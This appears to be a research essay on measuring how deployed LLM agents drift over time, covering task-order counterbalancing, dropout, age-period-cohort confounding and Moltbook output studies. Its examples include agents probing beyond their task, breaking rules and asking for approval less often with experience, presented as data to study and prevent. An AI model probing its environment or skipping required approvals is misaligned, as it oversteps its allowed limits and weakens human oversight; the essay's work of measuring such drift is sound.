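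Their reliability study followed 106 agents on the same nine models through 20 tasks. The exposure was how often an agent had checked the data before choosing a method in its earlier tasks, and the outcome was a wrong or missing answer in the next one. Each standard deviation increase in checking was associated with 18% lower odds of a bad answer (odds ratio 0.82, interval 0.67 to 0.98). Agents checked the data first in 83% of the first ten tasks and 68% of the last ten. If checking prevents errors, bad answers should have become more common, but they fell slightly, from 31% to 29%. The agents' notes may have helped them, or the later tasks may have been easier.

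### Every agent did the tasks in the same order

Neither study can distinguish between those explanations, because task 12 was always the same task and always came after the same 11 others. For the same reason, the fall in curiosity could mean either that agents learned that spare files are useless or that the later folders held duller files. The comparison between curious and other agents avoids this problem because it adjusts for the task.

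The remedy is to give each agent the tasks in a different random order. Random orders can still put some tasks near the start too often, and there are too many possible orders to use them all. Van der Linde (2026), in *A multi-mechanism partial counterbalancing approach for multi-session esports performance research in Counter-Strike*, also had 18 conditions to arrange and puts the number of possible orders at about 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Van der Linde's solution included a Latin square, in which every item appears once in every position.

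Here is a small one for four groups of agents and four tasks. In this invented case, the agents' curiosity depends only on the task. On task A, 40% of agents are tempted by the files, compared with 30% on task B and 20% on each of tasks C and D.

| Group | First task | Second task | Third task | Fourth task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 40% | B: 30% | D: 20% | C: 20% |
| 2 | B: 30% | C: 20% | A: 40% | D: 20% |
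| 3 | C: 20% | D: 20% | B: 30% | A: 40% |
| 4 | D: 20% | A: 40% | C: 20% | B: 30% |
| Average | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

If every agent had done the tasks in the order A, B, C, D, curiosity would have appeared to halve, from 40% to 20%. The column averages show that tenure had no effect. They would fall from left to right if curiosity really faded with experience.

In this square, called a Williams design, each task also comes directly after every other task exactly once. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, a study of how people rate sentences, used this design to balance any influence of one item on the next. That balance matters for agents with notebooks, since a note written during one task may affect the next. With 18 tasks, a full square needs 18 agents, so 162 agents would give each of nine models its own square.

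Task order can measurably affect an agent's results. On a text game of household chores, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) attributes a standard deviation of 1.8 to task order and 1.1 to the model's randomness. In *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026), one agent design succeeded on 57.5% to 63.8% of tasks across four shuffled orders, although some of that spread may be ordinary variation between runs.

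*Is One Score Enough?* (2026), which tests agents' memory systems, mostly used one task order per dataset because each new order means running the whole sequence again. In a cohort, each agent needs its own run anyway, so shuffling the tasks for each agent adds little computation. The main exception is work in which one task builds on another, where researchers can shuffle whole projects instead.

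### Nine models are still nine models

The 200 agents ran on nine models from five developers, an average of 22 agents per model. The statistical analysis accounts for the similarity between tasks done by the same agent, but not for the possibility that nine other models would have behaved differently. Treating the results as evidence about models in general would therefore be pseudoreplication at the model level.

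Suppose the true odds ratio varies from model to model, typically by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. Including this variation would widen the interval for curiosity from 1.08–3.55 to roughly 0.96–4.0, which includes 1, the value for no average effect. Enrolling 2,000 agents on the same nine models would reduce other sources of error but not the error from this variation. Even with unlimited agents, the interval would extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the estimate.

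This matters less to a firm that uses one of the nine models. But that firm needs an estimate for its own model, and 22 agents are probably too few for a precise one.

### Assigning the opportunity

Jiang and Colditz's objection to assigning curiosity is persuasive, but researchers can still run an experiment by varying the opportunity to be curious. For each agent, they could remove the spare files from a random half of its tasks. Each agent then provides its own comparison, and nobody tells it to be curious or incurious.

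This experiment could test a prediction from the cohort study. If curiosity causes a quarter of probing, removing the spare files should lower the probing rate from about 18% of tasks to 13.5%. With 1,800 independent tasks of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 percentage points. A study of the same size could probably detect the fall even if the tasks were somewhat dependent. If probing stayed at 18%, curiosity would look more like a symptom of a general tendency to explore than a cause of probing.

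The experiment would measure the effect of removing the files, which is not quite the same as the effect of opening them. An agent with nothing to browse in its folder might look elsewhere, and probing could even rise. The effect of removing files is more useful for a firm to know, since the preventive measure Jiang and Colditz suggest is limiting which files an agent can open.

### Agents that shape their own exposure

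Jiang and Colditz fixed the tasks, so their agents could influence their later experience only through their notes and what they did within each task. An agent in ordinary use has far more influence over what it experiences. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which an agent's decisions determine what goes into its memory, which then shapes its later decisions. Because such an agent partly chooses its own exposure, a link between a large memory and careless work could run in either direction. The large memory may lead to careless work, or careless agents may finish sooner, take on more tasks and accumulate more notes.

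In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested one part of this loop by assigning outcomes instead of behaviour. In 256 invented situations, an agent had to choose between two tools, and a log showed which was more reliable. A scripted earlier run had used the better tool and either succeeded or failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model then read it and chose a tool.

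After a chance failure, agents that read the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for agents that read an irrelevant note instead. Both groups saw the same log and knew about the failure. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and five of the eleven models showed little or no effect.

Nakayashiki measured only one choice. In a working agent, the effects of such a choice could build up. An agent that abandons the better tool stops collecting evidence that it works, and its log increasingly records use of the worse one. An observer might later find, correctly, that agents with long records of using the worse tool perform badly, but a single unlucky day might have caused this pattern.

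The direction of influence can be just as unclear between agents. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) studied agents that wrote to a public wiki during a timed evaluation between May and July 2026. Later agents seemed to pick up information from earlier ones' reports. Lütje first interpreted this as transmission but then withdrew that reading, partly because the agents had chosen which pages to visit and shared much of their behaviour. Similar agents may visit the same page and do similar things without learning anything from each other.

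Medicine has the same problem when treatment depends on a patient's condition. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the example of HIV before 2016, when patients began drug treatment only after their count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count, which affected later treatment decisions.

Suppose 100 of 200 assistants have become hasty by month two. Hasty assistants break a rule on 30% of requests and the others on 10%, whether or not a request is urgent. Managers like quick replies, so they give urgent work to 80 of the hasty assistants and 20 of the others. Assistants with urgent work then break the rule on 26% of requests, compared with 14% for the rest, which makes urgent work appear to cause breaches.

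Comparing hasty assistants only with each other would fix this problem. But if the study is also meant to measure memory's effect, and memory made the assistants hasty, the same comparison hides much of that effect. *Unstable hours, unequal health*, a study of American workers, explains that ordinary statistical adjustment can fail in this situation, where an earlier exposure has changed the variable that needs adjusting for.

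Weighting avoids the problem. Researchers weight each assistant by one divided by its probability of getting the work it got. A hasty assistant with urgent work counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 assistants, and a hasty one without it counts as 1/0.2 = 5. Once the careful assistants are weighted the same way, the groups with and without urgent work each represent 100 hasty and 100 careful assistants, and both have a breach rate of 20%. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* explains the general case. Researchers can treat memory as one exposure and urgent work as the next, then compare the breach rates expected under all four combinations. The method works only if they have recorded haste and anything else that influenced which assistants got which work.

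Researchers can also break the loop by replaying a fixed history to every agent. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *mini-psych-agent* that an agent in a replay never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes, and that the record may attribute choices to it that it would almost never make. Running some copies on a fixed history and letting others generate their own would help show how much of the drift comes from the agents' choices.

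### Agents that get switched off

Jiang and Colditz controlled the whole environment in both of their studies, so no agent left early. Deployed agents, however, can disappear at any time. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that only 13.1% of accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were still active after 72 hours.

Dropout distorts a study when it depends on the behaviour being measured. In a hypothetical firm with 100 agents, sixty break a rule on 5% of probes throughout. The other forty drift from 5% in month one to 15% in month three and 25% in month six, and the firm switches most of them off as complaints arrive.

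| Month | Drifting agents still running | Breach rate, agents still running | Breach rate if all 100 had stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 20 | 7.5% | 9% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.3% | 13% |

Averaging only the agents still running would show a small rise followed by a partial recovery, even though no agent recovered. Comparing agents by how long they have run would also be misleading, since those with the longest records are mostly the ones that experience didn't harm. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* describes the same pattern in factories, where the workers least susceptible to a hazard stay longest and accumulate the most exposure to it.

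Dropout can also make a cohort look stranger over time. Suppose 50 of 100 agents write blandly and 50 write eccentrically. If bored users switch off 40 of the bland agents and 10 of the eccentric ones, the share of eccentric agents rises from 50% to 80%, even though no agent has changed its style.

Weighting can help here as well. In month three, half of the drifting agents remain, so each counts twice, and the average returns to the correct 9%. By month six, only four remain, so each counts ten times. This gives the correct 13% here only because all the drifting agents behave alike. In a real firm, the last four would probably be the ones that had drifted least, and the estimate would be too low.

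It is better to lose fewer agents from the cohort. *Unstable hours, unequal health* kept following workers after they cut their hours or left their jobs, and counted health-related limits on work as an outcome instead of as missing data. A study of agents can similarly record the date and reason for every switch-off. It can also save a snapshot of an agent just before the firm switches it off and run the remaining probes on that snapshot, which no study of workers can do. The snapshot's scores show how far the agent had drifted by then, but not how much further it would have drifted.

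## Separating an agent's age from calendar time and starting version

As the agents in a cohort gain experience, calendar time advances by the same amount, so a steady decline in their scores could come from either. Keeping every agent in the cohort and improving the records can't solve this problem. Staggered starts allow old and new agents to be compared on the same day, which removes the influence of the date, but the new agents probably started on a later version of the model.

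### Three kinds of time and only two slopes

Sociologists have argued for decades about the same problem in people. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) illustrates the three effects with vocabulary. People learn words as they grow up and may lose some in old age (age). Television and the internet have reduced how much everyone reads (period). Later generations spent longer in education, which probably gave them larger vocabularies (cohort).

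An agent's age is its tenure, calendar time is the date of the probes, and its cohort is either its start date or its starting version. In most firms, start date and starting version go together because new agents usually get the newest release.

The difficulty comes from simple arithmetic. If age means time since the first task, then

$$\text{date} = \text{start date} + \text{age}$$

Suppose an agent's score $y$ changes in a straight line with age $a$, date $p$ and start date $c$, leaving out a constant:

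$$y = \alpha a + \pi p + \kappa c$$

Since $p = c + a$, this is the same as

$$y = (\alpha + \pi)\,a + (\pi + \kappa)\,c$$

The data can therefore give the two sums, $\alpha + \pi$ and $\pi + \kappa$, but not the three individual slopes. Adding any number to $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ and subtracting it from $\pi$ leaves both sums unchanged, so observing more agents wouldn't separate the slopes.

In an invented example, a firm starts a batch of purchasing agents in each of three months, always on the newest model. The table shows the percentage of probes on which the agents ask for approval.

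| Batch | When new | After 1 month | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started in month 0 | 90 | 87 | 84 |
| Started in month 1 | 89 | 86 | 83 |
| Started in month 2 | 88 | 85 | 82 |

Scores fall by 3 points with each month of age and by 1 point with each later batch, so $\alpha + \pi = -3$ and $\pi + \kappa = -1$. At least two stories fit all nine numbers exactly:

| Story | Age slope, $\alpha$ | Date slope, $\pi$ | Start slope, $\kappa$ |
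|---|---|---|---|
| Experience does harm, and so does something in the calendar | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Experience is harmless, the calendar does more harm, and newer versions are better | 0 | −3 | +2 |

For the batch that started in month 1 and was measured a month later, in month 2, the first row of the table gives 90 − 2 − 2 = 86, and the second gives 90 − 6 + 2 = 86.

Both explanations also predict that the oldest batch will score 81 in month 3, so a firm that only wants a forecast can use either one. They differ on what would happen if the firm cleared that batch's memories in month 3. Clearing them would raise the score from 81 to 87 if experience lowers it by 2 points a month, but would have no effect if experience is harmless.

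The problem affects only straight-line trends. Fosse and Winship point out that researchers can estimate bends and jumps without special assumptions. It is therefore fairly easy to spot a provider's update that lowers every score at once, like the one in the earlier schedule of staggered starts, but harder to spot a service that gets slightly worse every week.

### Narrowing output on Moltbook

The largest study of how agents change with age faced this problem. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments written on Moltbook between late January and mid-June 2026. They kept the 30,076 agents that posted on a regular schedule and had written at least ten texts.

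Their main measure was the variety of each agent's weekly output. They converted every text into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, then in effect averaged the distance between all pairs of texts by the same agent that week. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and two unrelated Reddit posts by different people have a distance of about 0.89. They also measured how far each agent's texts were from the nearest texts by other agents and from the nearest human texts on Reddit.

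Only 7,646 of the 30,076 agents were active in two or more weeks, so most contributed little to the results on ageing. The main comparison covers the first four weeks of 1,793 agents. Lai and colleagues estimated the effect of a week of age both by following the same agents from week to week and by comparing agents of different ages within the same calendar week. The table gives the slopes in thousandths per week, with 95% intervals.

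| Measure | Same agents over time | Different ages, same week |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of an agent's own output | −13.0 (−15.1 to −10.8) | −10.0 (−13.0 to −7.0) |
| Distance from other agents | −2.4 (−3.4 to −1.4) | −1.6 (−3.4 to 0.1) |
| Distance from human writing | +0.9 (0.2 to 1.5) | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.5) |

A fall of 0.013 a week adds up to about 0.04 between the first week and the fourth. That is small compared with the gap between agents observed for eight weeks, which averaged 0.49, and comparable Reddit users, who averaged 0.79. Of the 2,612 agents with at least four weeks of data, 65% became less varied, but the fall was statistically clear in only 13%, and 7% became clearly more varied.

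Lai and colleagues explain the identity in an appendix and accept that no statistical model can estimate all three slopes. But they argue that when the two comparisons agree, neither calendar time nor differences between batches of agents can explain the result. Both comparisons showed a fall in variety, so they attribute it to ageing. Distance from human writing rose only in the comparison that followed the same agents, so they attribute that rise to calendar time.

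### What agreement between the two slopes shows

Following an agent for a week makes it a week older on a date a week later, so the slope is $\alpha + \pi$. When two agents are measured in the same week, the one that is a week older also started a week earlier, so that slope is $\alpha - \kappa$. The difference between the slopes is

$$(\alpha + \pi) - (\alpha - \kappa) = \pi + \kappa$$

Agreement therefore shows only that $\pi + \kappa$, the weekly change in the scores of brand-new agents, is close to zero. For variety, the sum is −3.0 thousandths, which could easily be chance given the width of the intervals. New agents on Moltbook were apparently about equally varied regardless of when they joined.

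If either the calendar or the starting batch has no effect, a sum of zero means the other has none either, and the conclusion holds. But both could have effects that are equal and opposite, which would also sum to zero. Each row below exactly reproduces both published slopes for its measure.

| Measure | Age, $\alpha$ | Date, $\pi$ | Start, $\kappa$ | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | −10.0 | −3.0 | 0 | Batches don't differ |
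| Variety | −13.0 | 0 | −3.0 | The calendar has no effect |
| Variety | 0 | −13.0 | +10.0 | Ageing has no effect |
| Distance from human writing | −0.4 | +1.3 | 0 | Batches don't differ |
| Distance from human writing | +0.9 | 0 | +1.3 | The calendar has no effect |

Ageing could have no effect on variety only if conversation on Moltbook narrowed for everybody while each week's newcomers arrived with more varied material or better models. Two large, opposite trends seem less likely than one ageing effect. It is much more plausible that smaller trends of this kind explain part of the measured decline. If newcomers became 4 thousandths more varied each week, other things being equal, the ageing effect would be −6 thousandths a week instead of −10.

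Batches could differ by that much. Median first-week variety was 0.17 among all 30,076 agents but 0.52 among the 2,525 that had at least four weeks of data and an identifiable owner, so a shift in the kind of agent that joined could matter. A large shift is less likely in the main comparison, because it leaves out the short-lived agents that probably account for most of this gap.

The claim about human writing is weaker. Calling the rise a calendar effect assumes that $\kappa$ is zero, meaning there is no straight-line trend from one batch to the next. If agents instead moved away from human writing by 0.9 thousandths a week as they aged, and each batch of newcomers started 1.3 thousandths further away than the last, old and new agents would look much alike in any given week, as Lai and colleagues found. Newcomers might start further away because they run on newer models. Lai and colleagues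 acknowledge that the agents used a changing mix of models, whose influence they could not fully separate from that of the owners. The human texts also changed, because the team drew a new Reddit sample each month.

### A break in the data and a selected group

The Moltbook record contains one obvious calendar effect. In April the team lost its weekly collection of posts, and a collection in June recovered only what was still online, so coverage fell from nearly everything to about 60%. Variety then rose in every batch at once, regardless of age. The missing posts may have been the most repetitive ones, so the agents themselves may not have changed. The rise was noticeable because it was sudden. If the share of missing posts had grown slowly from the start, the rise in variety would have looked like a trend in the agents.

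Ageing also explains the results less well for agents that lasted at least eight weeks. Variety fell by 5.2 thousandths a week when the team followed these 520 agents over time, but by 14.6 when it compared agents of different ages in the same week. The intervals don't overlap (3.6 to 6.7 against 10.2 to 19.1), and $\pi + \kappa$ is +9.4, compared with −3.0 in the four-week group. Lai and colleagues still count the two slopes as agreeing because both are negative. If the decline had merely levelled off with age, both slopes should have become shallower. Either calendar time or batch differences must have affected variety, or the agents that survived for eight weeks were unusual in ways that differed by start date.

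The two methods' estimates are closest (−10.6 and −9.7) when the analysis includes only agents with at least four weeks of data and stops before the April break. Agents' output likely narrowed with age, but how much of the narrowing was due to age is much less certain than the published intervals suggest.

Output variety also does not measure an agent's values, because the distances depend on topic, genre, length and phrasing. An agent can write about the same subject all month and still refuse to leak a password. One owner told the researchers that he valued consistency most in agents, so he might welcome a fall in variety. Another noticed that his agent's replies had become repetitive and broadened its subject from food affordability to finance, which would tend to increase its variety without changing its principles.

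Edits like that one also make it hard to isolate the effect of memory. In a survey of 53 owners of relatively distinctive agents, 50 had changed their agent's set-up at some point. An agent's age on Moltbook therefore reflects both its accumulated experience and its owner's changes, and even a perfect estimate of $\alpha$ would combine the two effects.

### Constraints, visible and hidden

Researchers who need a single answer have to add information from outside the data. They most often do this by leaving out one factor, for example by assuming that starting version has no effect. Fosse and Winship object that this removes the factor's bends and jumps as well as its slope, even though researchers can check the data for bends and jumps. A careful researcher would at least test for them first, but finding none gives no information about the slope.

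In 1973, Mason and colleagues proposed the less drastic assumption that two neighbouring groups have equal effects. A later study of tuberculosis assumed this for ages 5–9 and 10–14. Even one such equality fixes all three slopes. Suppose the firm assumes that purchasing agents don't drift in their first month. In the straight-line table this forces $\alpha$ to be 0, so experience has no effect and newer versions are better. If the firm assumes instead that the first two batches were equally good, $\kappa$ is 0 and performance falls by 2 points with each month of experience. Both assumptions fit the data perfectly, so the firm can't use fit to choose between them.

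Small errors in the assumption also add up over time. If agents lose half a point in their first month, assuming no loss makes every slope wrong by half a point a month, or 6 points over a year.

The intrinsic estimator is meant to avoid such choices. The sociologists Yang Yang and Kenneth Land, among others, argued for it in *The Intrinsic Estimator for Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* (2008). Of all the sets of estimates that fit the data equally well, it selects the one whose squared estimates have the smallest sum. This produces a unique answer, but the true effects may not be the smallest ones that fit the data.

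"Smallest" also depends on what the researcher squares. A simplified version of the method shows this for the purchasing agents:

| What the method makes as small as possible | Age | Date | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares of the three slopes | −1.7 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Squares of the effects of all 3 ages, 5 dates and 3 batches | −2.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

Newer versions look slightly better in the first case and slightly worse in the second, although the data are the same.

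The sociologist Liying Luo showed in *Assessing Validity and Application Scope of the Intrinsic Estimator Approach* (2013) that the intrinsic estimator contains a hidden constraint on the age, date and cohort slopes, and that this constraint changes with the number of age, date and cohort groups. Luo concluded that researchers should not use the method to estimate these effects. Yang and Land (2013) replied that they had never presented it as a "magic bullet" and had been clear about when a model with all three factors is suitable.

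That reply doesn't remove the method's sensitivity to how effects are coded, which Luo and three colleagues then found in published examples. In *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes* (2016), they reanalysed death rates among American women. When they expressed each group's effect relative to the overall average, the results suggested that calendar-time effects had sharply raised death rates between 1975 and 1999. When they expressed it relative to the first group, the trend was flat. In an ordinary regression, this choice changes only how the results are expressed. Because it can change the intrinsic estimator's conclusions, the estimator is a poor basis for deciding whether to clear an agent's memory.

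### Why a hierarchical model prefers one kind of time

Yang and Land also introduced a hierarchical model, which many researchers have used for survey data. It fits a curve for age and treats the effects of dates and cohorts as random departures from that curve. Bell and Jones (2017) explain in *The hierarchical age–period–cohort model* that it produces an answer where the data alone can't because fitting it favors small random departures. In a study of American obesity that used the model, the survey dates covered 26 years and the birth years covered 95. A trend of one unit a year requires much larger departures over 95 years than over 26, so the model tends to assign the trend to survey dates, whatever caused it.

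Bell and Jones tested this by simulating data from one set of true effects and sampling it in two ways. When the sample covered a wide range of birth years and a narrow range of dates, the model attributed the trend to dates, which happened to be correct. When the ranges were reversed, it wrongly attributed the trend to birth years.

Bell and Jones also tested the model on the real obesity data, because its defenders had argued that exactly straight trends don't occur in real life and that simulations were an unproductive way to settle the matter. They reproduced the original result with the full dataset, but not with samples that covered only ten birth years each. Since people's weights can't depend on how a researcher samples them, this is strong evidence against using the model to separate straight-line trends.

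A firm that starts five batches of agents within two months and follows them for a year has a narrow range of start dates and a wide range of measurement dates. The model would then tend to attribute a decline to the starting version when calendar time had caused it.

### Bounds and sequential designs

A more modest approach is to accept a range. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, start from the two sums that the data do identify and add only assumptions that a researcher can defend. For the purchasing agents, the sums are −3 and −1. Suppose the firm is confident that experience doesn't make agents more careful ($\alpha \leq 0$) and that newer versions are no worse than older ones ($\kappa \geq 0$). Then

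$$-2 \leq \alpha \leq 0, \qquad -3 \leq \pi \leq -1, \qquad 0 \leq \kappa \leq 2$$

Experience lowers performance by at most 2 points a month, and something tied to calendar time lowers it by at least 1. These bounds may be enough to decide whether to clear memories. If clearing them is worthwhile only when they lower performance by more than 3 points a month, the firm can keep them.

The bounds are valid only if both assumptions are true, and either could be false. An agent's notes may remind it of the approval rule, and a new release can be worse at following instructions. An analysis like this may have to assume the direction of every trend. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) limited the range of its slopes by requiring exclusion to rise with age, fall over calendar time and be lower in later generations. Previous research supports each of these directions,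 but they aren't findings of the study because it assumed them. Its results show only how steep the trends might be.

In 1965 the psychologist K. Warner Schaie proposed sequential designs, in which researchers study several cohorts instead of one. They might follow each cohort through the same ages, compare the same ages on several dates, or measure the same cohorts on several dates. The purchasing table uses the first layout, with three batches measured at the same three ages. It gives both sums, where a single batch would give only $\alpha + \pi$, and it would reveal a sudden update. But any two of the time scales determine the third, so estimating separate slopes still requires an assumption about the factor left out.

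### Ageing an agent in a day

Held and Riebler (2013), in *Comment on “Assessing Validity and Application Scope of the Intrinsic Estimator Approach”*, trace the whole difficulty to the fact that people can't move along one time scale without moving along another. For example, a 30-year-old can't turn 40 without ten years passing, and someone born in 1950 can't turn 20 today.

Researchers can vary an agent's age and starting version independently of calendar time. If the suspected cause of drift is accumulated experience, the natural measure of age is the number of tasks completed, and an agent can work through 500 recorded tasks in a day. Researchers can also start an old model version today if they have its weights, so version no longer depends on start date. The start date itself should matter very little if all the agents of one version begin as copies of the same snapshot and work through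 the same recorded tasks, because every batch then has the same formative early experiences.

Clearing an agent's memory also separates its age from the date and version, because it resets the agent's experience to zero without changing either. This is why the two explanations for the purchasing agents' behavior led to different predictions about clearing the memories, even though both fit every score in the table.

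Researchers can measure the effects of age, calendar time and starting version by combining two levels of each. In this invented study, they use two open-weight versions, both available from the start, and measure agents in March and in September. On each date they make fresh copies of each version. Half the copies do no work before the probes, and half first complete the same 500 tasks. The date can still affect the scores because the agents use live websites and outside tools that may change between the two dates. The cells show the percentage of probes on which the agents ask for approval.

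| Version | Date | No tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | March | 88 | 82 |
| Old | September | 85 | 79 |
| New | March | 92 | 86 |
| New | September | 89 | 83 |

Each effect is a difference between two averages of four cells. Agents with 500 tasks average 82.5 and agents with none average 88.5, so experience lowers the average by 6 points. The September average is 84 and the March average is 87, so the later date lowers it by 3. The new version averages 87.5 and the old one 83.5, so the new version raises it by 4. Every agent contributes to all three estimates. If each cell's average has an independent random error of 2 points, each effect has an error of about 1.4.

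An ordinary firm would see only some of these cells. It might start an old-version agent in March at 88 and find it at 79 in September, a fall of 9 points. It might then compare that agent with a newcomer on the new version, which scores 89 in September, a gap of 10. The two comparisons give similar results, much as they did for variety on Moltbook, because the later date lowers scores almost as much as the new version raises them. Experience accounts for only 6 points of each difference.

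The full design can also show whether the effects depend on one another, which the statistical methods handle badly. Fosse and Winship note that each interaction a researcher adds to the usual model makes the identification problem worse. With the full design, researchers only need to compare the four rows. Experience lowers the score by 6 points in each. If the last cell were 77 instead of 83, experience would lower the score by 12 points for the new version in September and by 6 in the other three rows. The average drop of 7.5 points would then describe none of the four situations, and the researchers should look for whatever had changed how the new version used its notes.

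The estimate for experience is the most useful of the three. The other two depend on a single pair of dates and a single pair of versions, so researchers can learn little from them about how calendar time or new releases affect agents in general, however many copies they run.

### How the three factors become tied together again

Counting age in tasks doesn't help if every agent works at the same pace. At 100 tasks a week, an agent's task count is its age in weeks multiplied by 100, so the original identity still holds. Slight differences in workload technically break this identity but leave the estimates very imprecise. It is better to randomly assign clearly different paces, such as 50 and 200 tasks a week. Without random assignment, busier agents may also be getting more urgent work. Starting versions should vary too, so new agents shouldn't all start on the newest one.

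Hosted models create a different difficulty because providers retire them. If the old version is no longer available in September, the remaining six cells still give all three effects, as long as the effects are additive, but researchers can't check whether the later date would have affected the old version the same way as the new one.

It is worse if the new version also wasn't available in March. Only the top and bottom rows of the table remain, and their averages are 85 and 86. That 1-point rise combines the change of date with the change of version, and nothing in the data can separate them. But both rows still show that experience costs 6 points, because each compares agents with and without it on one date and one version. A firm that wants to know only what memory does can therefore manage with whatever version is available, provided it runs new and experienced copies side by side.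 (A silent change to a hosted model while the copies are working could still upset the comparison.)

Researchers can avoid model retirement by using an open-weight model, since they can store the files and run them for years. But a firm whose agents use a hosted model may learn little from the results if the open model responds differently to an agent's notes than the hosted one does.

The most serious doubt is whether 500 tasks in a day age an agent the same way six months of use would. Some memory software deletes or merges notes according to their date, so it may do nothing to notes that are all a few hours old. Researchers can sometimes deal with this by changing the clock the software reads, but they can't speed up events that depend on people, such as a customer noticing a mistake after a week or an owner occasionally rewriting the instructions.

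Researchers can test the shortcut with a small group of agents working at normal speed. Suppose they start some old-version copies in March and spread the same 500 tasks over six months. In September these copies score 76, while the copies that did all the tasks just before the probes score 79, as in the table. Both groups have the same version, number of tasks and measurement date. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the shortcut missed about a third of the total 9-point decline, and the researchers should first check what the memory software did to the notes during the six months.
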